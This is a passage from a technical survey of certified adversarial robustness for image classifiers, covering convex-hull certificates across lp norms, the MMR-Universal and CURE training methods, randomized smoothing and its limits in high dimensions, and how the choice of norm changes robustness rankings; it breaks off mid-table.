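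For p = 2, the hull improves most on the union when ε_1/ε_∞ is √d, where its radius is about 3.8 times as large for MNIST and 5.3 times as large for CIFAR-10. At the usual l1 and l∞ budgets for CIFAR-10, the hull radius of 0.614 would cover the usual l2 budget of 0.5, while the union radius is only 0.218.

### Why a linear classifier gets the hull

If the boundary plane of a linear classifier misses both balls, they lie on the same side of it, because they share a centre. Each side of a plane is convex, so that side also contains their convex hull. A curved boundary, however, can bend into a notch without touching either ball.

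The distance formula for linear classifiers gives the same radius with less geometry than the paper's proof, which works through the faces of the hull. Let m be the logit margin and w the weights. The l1 certificate requires m/‖w‖_∞ ≥ ε_1, so no weight can exceed m/ε_1 in absolute value. The l∞ certificate requires m/‖w‖_1 ≥ ε_∞, so the absolute weights add up to at most m/ε_∞. The lp distance is m/‖w‖_q, which is smallest for the w with the largest lq norm within these two limits.

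The lq norm is largest when the weights are concentrated in as few coordinates as possible. The worst classifier therefore has k weights at the limit m/ε_1, one smaller weight of α · m/ε_1, and zeros elsewhere. Its lq norm is (m/ε_1)(k + α^q)^(1/q), and dividing m by this norm gives the bound in Theorem 3.1.

The calculation also shows why the guarantee does not depend on the dimension d. In the MNIST example, the worst classifier uses ten pixels with equal weights and ignores the other 774, so adding more pixels to the image would not change the guarantee. The shortest l2 perturbation moves each of the ten pixels by 0.1.

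### Linear regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the input to every unit is a linear function v·x + a of the image x, and so are the class scores. A unit switches where its function is zero, which is a plane. The planes of all the hidden units enclose a polytope around the image, called its linear region.

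The lp distance from the image to a unit's plane is |v·x + a| / ‖v‖_q. Let d_B be the smallest of these distances, and let d_D be the distance to the nearest decision boundary of the linear function that applies in the region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, proved two results for any p:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, the robust distance r_p(x) is exactly d_D, because the nearest point of that decision boundary lies inside the region.
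- If d_B < d_D, then r_p(x) ≥ d_B, because the class can't change before a unit switches.

Theorem 4.1 of the 2019 paper removes the need to repeat this for every p. For a correctly classified image, let ρ_1 and ρ_∞ be the smaller of d_B and d_D in l1 and l∞, respectively. No boundary plane cuts the l1 ball of radius ρ_1 or the l∞ ball of radius ρ_∞, so none cuts the convex hull of the two balls. The network is therefore linear on the hull, and its prediction is constant there. Putting ρ_1 and ρ_∞ into the hull formula gives a certificate for every p between 1 and ∞.

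For example, suppose a classifier uses the network that computes the larger of two pixels as max(a − b, 0) + b, with a ReLU also applied to b. The classifier predicts the first class when this maximum is below 0.95, and the image is (0.7, 0.3). The distances are as follows.

| Plane | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b, where the first unit switches | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.2 |
| b = 0, where the second unit switches | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
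| a = 0.95, where the class changes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In l1 and l2, the decision boundary is closer than any point where a unit switches, so the certified distance of 0.25 is exact. In l∞, a unit switches at 0.2, before the decision boundary at 0.25, so the certified distance is only 0.2. From ρ_1 = 0.25 and ρ_∞ = 0.2 alone, Theorem 4.1 gives an l2 radius of 0.243, slightly less than the 0.25 from the direct l2 calculation.

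A guarantee on the convex hull of the l1 and l∞ balls requires distances to the planes. Other verifiers can prove that the class stays constant on a ball that spans many linear regions, but one such proof for each norm covers only the union of the two balls.

### A training penalty that enlarges the regions

Croce and colleagues note that the linear regions of an ordinarily trained network are too small to give a meaningful certificate. Their remedy is a training penalty, the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR), that pushes the planes away from the training images in one chosen norm. MMR-Universal, the version in the 2019 paper, does this in l1 and l∞ together. A plane at l1 distance t_1 and l∞ distance t_∞ from a training image contributes

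λ_1 · max(0, 1 − t_1/γ_1) + λ_∞ · max(0, 1 − t_∞/γ_∞).

The contribution falls to zero once the plane is at least γ_1 away in l1 and γ_∞ away in l∞. The weights λ_1 and λ_∞ set the strength of the two terms. MMR-Universal averages this quantity over the k_B nearest unit planes and, separately, over the decision boundaries with all other classes. It then adds both averages to the usual training loss. Distances to decision boundaries are signed, so a misclassified image has a negative distance and receives a larger penalty.

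Although the certificate depends only on the nearest plane, Croce and Hein apply the penalty to the nearest 20% of unit planes and reduce the share to 5% during training. Moving many planes together enlarges the region faster. It also helps verifiers that search beyond the region, since these work best when few units can switch. The best values of γ were usually one to two times the radius used for testing.

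### Certified and attacked errors on four datasets

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein chose the l2 radius slightly below the value that the hull formula gives for the other two:

| Dataset | l1 radius | l∞ radius | l2 radius | l2 radius from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 |
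| Traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

On undefended networks, no adversarial example from an l1 attack fell inside the l∞ ball, and none from an l∞ attack fell inside the l1 ball. A defence must therefore deal with two separate sets of perturbations.

The next table compares MMR-Universal with the certified training method of Wong and Kolter, which handles one norm at a time. Each pair gives the attacked error and the certified error in per cent. The attacked error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one attack, and the certified error is the share that the verifiers did not prove robust. In the union column, the attacker may use any of the three balls.

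| Dataset and training | Clean error | Union | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞ only | 1.2 | 4.8 / 100 | 3.6 / 100 | 2.8 / 100 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| MNIST, l2 only | 1.1 | 10.3 / 100 | 2.4 / 100 | 2.3 / 6.6 | 10.3 / 10.3 |
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 3.0 | 12.4 / 20.8 | 6.4 / 20.8 | 6.2 / 10.4 | 12.4 / 12.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, l∞ only | 21.7 | 43.6 / 100 | 42.7 / 100 | 30.5 / 99.2 | 32.4 / 32.4 |
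| Fashion-MNIST, l2 only | 13.1 | 66.7 / 86.8 | 15.8 / 19.8 | 15.9 / 19.9 | 66.7 / 86.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MMR-Universal | 18.6 | 43.5 / 52.9 | 25.0 / 52.4 | 24.3 / 37.4 | 43.5 / 44.3 |
| Traffic signs, l∞ only | 15.6 | 87.8 / 100 | 87.8 / 100 | 41.1 / 77.7 | 36.1 / 36.6 |
| Traffic signs, l2 only | 14.4 | 57.6 / 100 | 46.5 / 100 | 30.8 / 35.3 | 57.0 / 63.0 |
| Traffic signs, MMR-Universal | 16.0 | 51.6 / 52.4 | 49.7 / 51.5 | 34.3 / 34.6 | 47.0 / 47.0 |
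| CIFAR-10, l∞ only | 38.9 | 51.9 / 100 | 51.9 / 100 | 39.9 / 66.1 | 46.6 / 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 only | 40.2 | 54.0 / 100 | 47.3 / 100 | 44.6 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 47.0 | 63.8 / 64.6 | 56.4 / 63.4 | 51.9 / 53.6 | 63.8 / 63.8 |

Certified training in one norm almost never gave a usable certificate for the union. Among the ten other training methods in the paper, the lowest certified union errors were 99.9% on MNIST, 86.8% on Fashion-MNIST, 80.9% on traffic signs and 98.0% on CIFAR-10. MMR-Universal's errors were far lower on every dataset.

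A classifier with a certified error of 100% may still be robust. On MNIST, the network with l∞ training had an error of only 4.8% under attack, so its true error in the union could be anywhere from 4.8% to 100%. MMR-Universal has a clear, proven advantage in robustness only on traffic signs, where its certified union error of 52.4% is below the attacked error of every other network except one with adversarial training in all three norms (45.2%).

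On CIFAR-10, obtaining the guarantee may have reduced actual robustness as well as clean accuracy. Under attack, the MMR-Universal network misclassified 63.8% of images, compared with 51.9% and 54.0% for the single-norm methods. The true errors of these networks are unknown, so MMR-Universal might still be better, but the attack results provide no evidence of this.

The remaining gap between attacked and certified error depends partly on the verifier. In l∞, the researchers could also use mixed-integer programming, an exact method that was too slow in l1 and l2. The two errors therefore nearly coincide in l∞, while on MNIST they differ by 14 percentage points in l1.

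Croce and Hein also tested whether the penalty has to cover both norms. On MNIST, they combined the penalty in l1 with adversarial training in l∞, and the certified l∞ error was 100%. With the penalty in l∞ and adversarial training in l1, the certified error was 100% in l1 and l2. Adversarial training made the networks harder to attack in the norm the penalty left out, but didn't make them easier to verify.

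### Small networks, small radii and large regions

The networks had only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units. A larger architecture brought no significant improvement. On MNIST, it lowered the attacked union error from 12.4% to 8.8%, but the certified union error rose from 20.8% to 48.8% because the researchers had to drop the exact l∞ method, which required too much computation. In l1 and l2, where the verifier was unchanged, the certified errors fell to 11.2% and 6.9%, so the verifier was the main obstacle.

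The CIFAR-10 radii are also only a sixth of the customary budget in l1, a fifth in l2 and a quarter in l∞. Even so, the network's clean error was 47.0%, compared with 23.3% for the same network with ordinary training.

The need for large linear regions is probably part of the reason. Theorem 4.1 covers an l∞ radius of 2/255 only if no hidden unit switches anywhere in that ball, so the network must be linear there. But a network can represent complicated classes only if its units switch. The requirement is also stricter than robustness, since a unit can switch without changing the predicted class, as the two-pixel example showed.

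The experiments test only l1, l2 and l∞, so the claim to cover every p rests on the theorem. The verifiers used to certify images don't establish linearity, and the paper doesn't report how many images Theorem 4.1 would certify by itself. Without linearity, the guarantees for other values of p are smaller. For an MNIST image certified on all three balls, the guaranteed l4 radius is only 0.102, the shortest l4 length outside their union. It would be 0.178 if the hull also lay inside one linear region.

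### Later certified training for several norms

Most later work on certified training has used a single norm. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, describes practical deterministic training as still focused on l∞. A box of possible pixel values is easy to track through a network because each unit needs only a lower and an upper limit. The exact shape of an l2 ball is hard to track after even one linear layer and a ReLU. The benchmark's seven-layer network has over ten million parameters, whereas one l2 verification method it cites used networks with 192 hidden units.

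*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combines l1 and l2 on a much deeper network, a ResNet-110, with certificates that hold with high probability instead of certainty. The method finds the most common prediction under Gaussian noise, which suits l2, and under uniform noise, which suits l1. If the two predictions agree, it keeps the larger radius in each norm, and if they conflict, it abstains.

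On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise alone gave an average certified radius of 0.742 in both l1 and l2. The two values are equal because an l2 ball contains the l1 ball of the same radius. Adding uniform noise raised the l1 average to 0.783 and left the l2 average unchanged, with a clean accuracy of 60.3%. The method doesn't target l∞.

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) returned to deterministic certificates for l1, l2 and l∞. They call their method, CURE, the first deterministic framework of this kind, although MMR-Universal came five years earlier. CURE finds an adversarial example in l2 and another in l∞, puts a small box around each, and computes bounds on the class scores over each box. The simplest version trains on whichever box gives the larger loss.

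The full version has two additions. The first brings the score limits for l2 and l∞ closer together on images that the network already certifies in one norm. The second mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the certified update. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, the simple version certified 16.8% of images in the union. The first addition raised this to 23.6%, and both together raised it to 26.3%.

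The table gives certified union accuracy, in per cent, for seven-layer networks. The verifier checked 1,000 images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 170 on Tiny ImageNet, where differences of a few points are therefore unreliable.

| Dataset | Radii in l1, l2 and l∞ | l∞ training only | l2 training only | Full CURE | Clean accuracy of full CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
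| MNIST | 2, 1, 0.3 | 38.5 | 0 | 70.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 61.2 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 3.5 | 0 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 22.4 | 29.7 |

MMR-Universal certified 79.2% of MNIST images with the same l1 and l∞ radii as the first row and a smaller l2 radius. In that row, CURE reached 97.5% and the network trained only for l∞ reached 94.9%. In 2019, networks trained only for l∞ had no images certified in the union at similar radii. Most of the progress on this test therefore came from better single-norm training, larger networks and stronger verifiers, while training for several norms added 2.6 points.

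Its benefit is much clearer at the larger CIFAR-10 radii, where the l∞-trained network had a certified accuracy of 36.3% in l∞ but only 6.0% in l2 and 3.8% in l1. Full CURE reached 34.2%, 28.1% and 32.0%, losing about two points in l∞ and gaining more than twenty in each of the other norms. Fine-tuning an l∞-trained network with the first addition gave a higher union accuracy than full CURE, 29.3%, though clean accuracy fell to 40.2%. Jiang and colleagues don't report attacks on these image classifiers, so some of the gain may come from networks that are easier to verify rather than harder to fool.

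At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, the certified union accuracy equals the l∞ accuracy for both networks, so the l1 and l2 balls excluded no further images. The 0.9-point advantage is nine images out of 1,000. The l1 radius is 0.5, a quarter of the one in the MMR-Universal experiments, so the two sets of CIFAR-10 results aren't comparable.

CURE trains only on l2 and l∞ perturbations and tests l1 afterwards. Jiang and colleagues explain that l1 verification has looser bounds, needs more computation and has less mature software. Even for l2, they train with boxes instead of l2 balls, which they acknowledge can lose precision. Because the method does not try to keep the network linear around each image, its certificates for values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ cover only the union of the balls, not the larger radius that the hull would give.

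## Randomized smoothing: an l2 certificate and its limits in other norms

Deterministic verifiers must track a set of perturbed images through every layer of a network, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomized smoothing can be applied without knowing the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through the network and returns the most common class. The more often that class appears, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the result. Nandi and colleagues used this method for their combined l1 and l2 certificates. With Gaussian noise, the certified region is an l2 ball, and several groups have looked for noise that works as well in other norms.

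### The smoothed classifier and its l2 radius

Let f be any classifier, and let η be noise whose entries are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g predicts

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + η.

Let ρ be the probability that f returns this top class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if ρ is above 1/2, g keeps its prediction for every perturbation with

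‖δ‖_2 < σ Φ⁻¹(ρ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable is below Φ⁻¹(ρ) with probability ρ. The formula treats all other classes as one. A separate upper bound ρ_B on the probability of the runner-up class gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − Φ⁻¹(ρ_B)), which is at least as large.

For σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(ρ) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Increasing σ enlarges the radius only if f can still classify the noisy image reliably, because ρ falls as the noise obscures the image. The guarantee applies only to g, and f itself may be as easy to attack as any undefended network.

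The proof uses the worst possible f for a fixed perturbation δ, given only that f returns the top class with probability ρ under noise around x. The worst f is the classifier that meets this condition and returns that class least often under noise around x + δ. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, it returns a different class where the noise density around x + δ is highest relative to the density around x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these densities depends only on the position along δ, so the worst classifier is linear and its boundary is perpendicular to δ.

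That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(ρ) from x. Moving towards it by ‖δ‖_2 lowers the probability of the top class to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − ‖δ‖_2 / σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖_2 is below σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

The earlier estimate of the l2 distance from random noise used the same relation, but only as an approximation, because a real boundary may curve. For the smoothed classifier, the relation gives a lower bound, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

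No proof that uses only ρ can certify a perturbation longer than the radius, because the worst-case linear classifier for that perturbation has the same ρ and changes its prediction. The certified set is therefore exactly an l2 ball. If f is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and the radius equals the true l2 distance to the decision boundary.

Earlier proofs used differential privacy or Rényi divergence and gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025) describes worst-case arguments like the one above as the best-performing approach.

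### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower confidence limit for ρ. If the limit is above 1/2, they put it into the formula to get a radius; otherwise the procedure abstains. The probability that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

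Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound that can fail with a known, small probability. The CLEVER score has no such limit on its error, because it depends on a maximum that samples can miss. Smoothing depends only on an average, which rare points affect little.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower confidence limit on the class probability is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) points out that tests of such methods typically cover only 1% of the ImageNet validation set because certification is so slow.

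Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, choosing the best σ for each radius. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% with the σ chosen for radius 0.5 to 44% with the σ chosen for radius 3. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 37% for smoothing, but its guarantee is deterministic and takes one forward pass instead of 100,000.

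In ordinary use, a system can classify with far fewer copies and abstain when no class clearly leads. An attacker can exploit this within the certified radius by pushing ρ to just above 1/2. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right answer, but the system often abstains.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to replace most of the sampling with an analytic calculation on class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than an image. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation.

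The base classifier must also recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same Gaussian noise. Lin and colleagues say their method doesn't need such training. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of a classifier trained on clean images. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together, and the radius formula stays the same. A good denoiser can raise ρ and therefore the l2 radius, but it doesn't change how that radius converts to other norms.

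### Converting the radius

An l2 ball contains the lp ball of the same radius for every p up to 2. For larger p, the radius has to shrink by the factor from the norm inequalities, and Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the general form. With all rivals lumped together it is

σ Φ⁻¹(ρ) / d^(1/2 − 1/p), for p ≥ 2.

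The table applies it to σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99.

| p | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 224 by 224 images, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| ∞ | 0.0210 (5.35/255) | 0.0030 (0.76/255) |

These are the largest radii that Gaussian noise can certify from ρ alone, because the certified set is exactly the l2 ball. On CIFAR-10, the l2 radius is more than twice the customary l2 budget, but the l∞ radius is only two thirds of the l∞ budget and the l1 radius is a tenth of the l1 budget.

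On the larger images, the l∞ radius is less than a fifth of the 4/255 that Scionis and colleagues use. Certifying 4/255 would take an l2 radius of 6.1. Because 100,000 samples cap the radius at 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which exceeds the pixel range of 0 to 1.

### Matching the noise to the norm

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise from an l1 ball does not protect best against l1 perturbations, contrary to the natural guess that noise from an lp ball is best against lp perturbations.

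Suppose the noise is uniform over some region S. Perturbing the image shifts the region by the same amount, so the probability of the top class can fall by at most the share of S that the shifted copy does not cover. The best region of a given volume loses the smallest share under the worst allowed perturbation.

For l1, that region is a cube, which is an l∞ ball. If each entry of the noise is uniform between −λ and λ, changing one entry of the image by t uncovers t/(2λ) of the cube. Changing several entries uncovers at most the sum of their shares, ‖δ‖_1/(2λ). The top class keeps a majority as long as this is below ρ − 1/2, so the certified l1 radius is

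2λ(ρ − 1/2), with λ = √3 σ.

For l2, the best region to sample noise from is a ball. For l∞, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a polytope with twelve rhombic faces in three. Physicists call these shapes Wulff crystals, which minimise the surface energy of a crystal. In the dimensions of real images, the l∞ shape is too complicated to sample from, but a ball approximates it well, so Yang and colleagues expected round noise to suit l∞ too. In their tests on CIFAR-10, round noise gave stronger l∞ certificates than noise with cubic or l1-shaped contours.

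The optimality result holds only for images on which ρ is barely above 1/2. The next table gives the l1 radius for three kinds of noise with σ = 0.5 and shows why this restriction matters. Laplace noise, the earlier choice for l1, has independent entries that are mostly small and occasionally large.

| ρ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.337 | 0.245 |
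| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.569 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 1.163 | 1.383 |

At the same σ, uniform noise certifies a larger l1 radius than Gaussian noise only when ρ is below about 0.93, and its radius can never exceed λ. It still works best in practice, because an evaluator can choose σ, and certifying large radii requires strong noise, which keeps ρ well below 1. For example, to certify an l1 radius of 2 with σ = 1.75, ρ must reach 83% with uniform noise, 87% with Gaussian noise and 90% with Laplace noise. Kumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that ρ depends on σ and hardly at all on the shape of the noise, so the noise that requires the lowest ρ certifies the most images.

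### A deterministic certificate in l1

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ_1 Certified Robustness*, found a way to get the same l1 guarantee without random sampling. Their method doesn't add noise to a pixel value but splits the pixel range at a random point. For λ of at least 0.5, it works as follows:

1. For each entry x_i, choose a split point s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
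2. If s_i is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals. Replace x_i by the midpoint of the interval that contains it.
3. If s_i is above 1, replace x_i by 0.5, which reveals nothing about the original value.

An entry of 0.3 becomes 0.35 if the split is at 0.7, and 0.6 if the split is at 0.2. An entry and its perturbed version give different results only if the split falls between them, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that at least one entry differs is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖_1/(2λ), the same as for uniform noise.

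This sum is a valid limit whether or not the split points are independent, so a single random number can set all of them, with a fixed offset for each entry. Because an 8-bit image has only 256 levels, about 510λ values of that number are enough. Levine and Feizi run the network once for each value and count the results, which gives the exact class probabilities. At σ = 3.5, this takes about 3,100 passes instead of 100,000, and 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

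Using the same random draw for every entry fails for added noise, because shifting all entries equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. The noise therefore has no effect on a classifier that uses only the difference between two pixels, and that classifier can always separate (0.8, 0.2) from (0.6, 0.4).

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at five l1 radii. Levine and Feizi produced the uniform and splitting results on CIFAR-10, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues. Stability training penalises the network when its outputs for an image and a noisy copy differ.

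| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 71 | 58 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, stability training | 71 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, splitting | 72 | 63 | 51 | 43 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, splitting, stability training | 71 | 61 | 49 | 43 | 36 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
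| ImageNet, uniform, stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

Each entry uses the best noise level for its radius, so a row can combine results from several classifiers. At medium noise levels, splitting does better mainly because exact counting removes the safety margin that sampling needs. At high levels, the split images are also easier for the network to classify. Strong uniform noise produces a wide range of values that carry no information about the original pixel, and the network has to learn to ignore all of them, whereas splitting produces only one such value, 0.5. Adding a denoising layer did not close the gap between the two methods.

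The largest radius in the table is only a third of the usual l1 budget of 12. Uniform or splitting noise could certify a radius of 12 only if σ exceeded 6.9, and splitting noise already replaces about 92% of the image's entries with 0.5 at σ = 3.5.

### The limit for p above 2

In l∞, changing the noise helps much less. Kumar and colleagues show why with a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all entries. If the noise is independent in each entry with standard deviation σ, its sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who raises every entry by t raises the sum by td, so a t of order σ/√d is enough to overcome the noise. The lp norm of this perturbation is t · d^(1/p), or about σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p). The choice of noise distribution hardly matters, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly normal.

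Their theorem covers noise that is independent, symmetric and identically distributed in every entry, with a continuous distribution. With all rivals lumped together, no certificate that uses only the class probabilities can exceed

σ / (√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p) · √(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.99, this is 3.04 times the Gaussian radius. In the example with σ = 0.5, better noise could raise the l∞ radius to at most 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 at d = 150,528. At these values of σ and ρ, the theorem does not rule out the usual budget on CIFAR-10, but it does rule out 4/255 on the larger images.

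Uniform noise, the best choice for l1, does far worse than Gaussian noise in l∞. Shifting the noise cube, which has side 2λ, by t in every coordinate leaves a fraction (1 − t/(2λ))^d of its volume overlapping the original. This fraction falls below one half when t is about 1.4λ/d, so the certified radius shrinks as 1/d instead of the 1/√d for Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues give the exact radius as 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)). In the CIFAR-10 example it is 0.097/255, about 1/55 of the Gaussian radius.

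*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) converts an l2 certificate to l∞ and describes a direct l∞ certificate for its multi-dimensional uniform noise as an open problem. The formula for the cube suggests that a direct certificate would gain little when many features can change.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It shows that, for p above 2, a guarantee at a fixed lp radius that holds for every base classifier requires noise whose standard deviation grows at least as fast as d^(1/2 − 1/p) in 99% of the entries. In l∞ this rate is √d, so the noise eventually hides the image.

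Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing, with the certified l2 radius divided by √d, is almost optimal for l∞. This is true of how the required noise grows with d, but their constants are too loose to show it for real images. For an l∞ radius of 4/255 at d = 150,528 and a gap of 0.5 between the top two class probabilities, their explicit bound requires a root-mean-square noise of 0.30 per entry, while Gaussian smoothing needs a σ of about 9. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude noise that does much better than Gaussian at this image size.

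Yang and colleagues prove the same rate for an even wider family of noise distributions, which may also vary with the image. They consider binary classification and assume that the certificate uses only ρ. They also require that smoothing doesn't make clearly different images indistinguishable, because otherwise a constant classifier would count as perfectly robust. Under these assumptions, the radius is at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2) for p > 2 and cannot grow with d for p ≤ 2. Consistent with this, the certified radii in the l1 table are similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

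### Ways round the limit

Higher resolution might offset the loss of radius. Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger version of the same image tolerates a larger σ, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise. If σ could grow as √d with ρ unchanged, the l∞ radius would not shrink as d increased.

Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 at resolutions of 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side. At a fixed σ of 0.12, ρ rose enough with resolution to increase the certified radius even for p above 2. The gain did not extend to ImageNet, a harder task. With σ = 0.25, the median l2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the l∞ radius was smaller on ImageNet by nearly the full factor of 7. People usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need fine detail, which noise destroys first.

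Kumar and colleagues recommend noise that adapts to the image. Yang and colleagues' theorem already covers such noise, so adapting the noise can't beat the rate on its own. Splitting noise belongs to the same class, so an l∞ version that used only ρ would face the same limit.

Using more information about the base classifier is more promising, because it could rule out worst cases such as a network whose output depends only on the sum of its input's entries. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that does this by computing many statistics of the network's output, but it is 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead adds the classifier's Lipschitz continuity to the radius calculation to narrow the gap between certified and measured robustness. Such a certificate falls outside the assumptions of the negative results. Certificates that treat all classes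 jointly might also fall outside them, because current methods compare only the top two classes.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that the l2 radius also shrinks with the dimension d, and proposes dual smoothing as a remedy. The argument starts from a proof that the l2 radius is at most 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share ρ of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. The l2 radius shrinks only if σ has to fall as images grow.

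## Whether the norm changes which classifier looks more robust

Distances in different norms aren't comparable, and the ranking of two classifiers by robustness can also depend on the norm, even if both are linear.

### Two linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, r_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, so changing the norm multiplies the distance of every image by the same number. Risse and colleagues conclude that the classifier's robustness curves in any two norms have the same shape. Let R_p(ε) be the share of images that it gets wrong under some perturbation of lp size up to ε. For two norms p and s with dual exponents q and t,

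R_p(ε) = R_s(cε), where c = ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖_t.

The factor c depends on the weights, so changing the norm can stretch one classifier's curve more than another's. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers whose curves cross in l2 but not in l∞.

The same thing happens in a small example with two pixels, a and b. Classifier A predicts the first class when a > 0.5, and classifier B predicts it when a + b > 1. The test set has two images of the first class, (0.7, 0.55) and (0.8, 0.7), and two of the second, (0.3, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.3). Both classifiers label all four correctly. The images of the second class mirror those of the first, so their distances to each classifier's decision boundary are the same.

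| Norm | Distances for A | Distances for B | More robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.125 and 0.25 | A |
| l2 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.177 and 0.354 | Depends on the budget |
| l1 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | B |

At an l2 budget of 0.19, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At 0.32, A has 0% and B still has 50%. A is at least as robust as B at every l∞ budget, while B is at least as robust as A at every l1 budget. A relies on one pixel, so its distances to the decision boundary are the same in every norm. B spreads its weight over two pixels, so its distances are √2 times as large in l2 as in l∞, and twice as large in l1 as in l∞.

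### Crossing curves in trained networks

Curves can also cross within a single norm. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Evaluating at a single budget can therefore make either classifier look more robust, depending on the budget chosen.

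They found the same problem in small CIFAR-10 networks from the work on certified training. The table shows their l∞ error rates converted to robust accuracy, in per cent. These figures are upper bounds because they come from attacks.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
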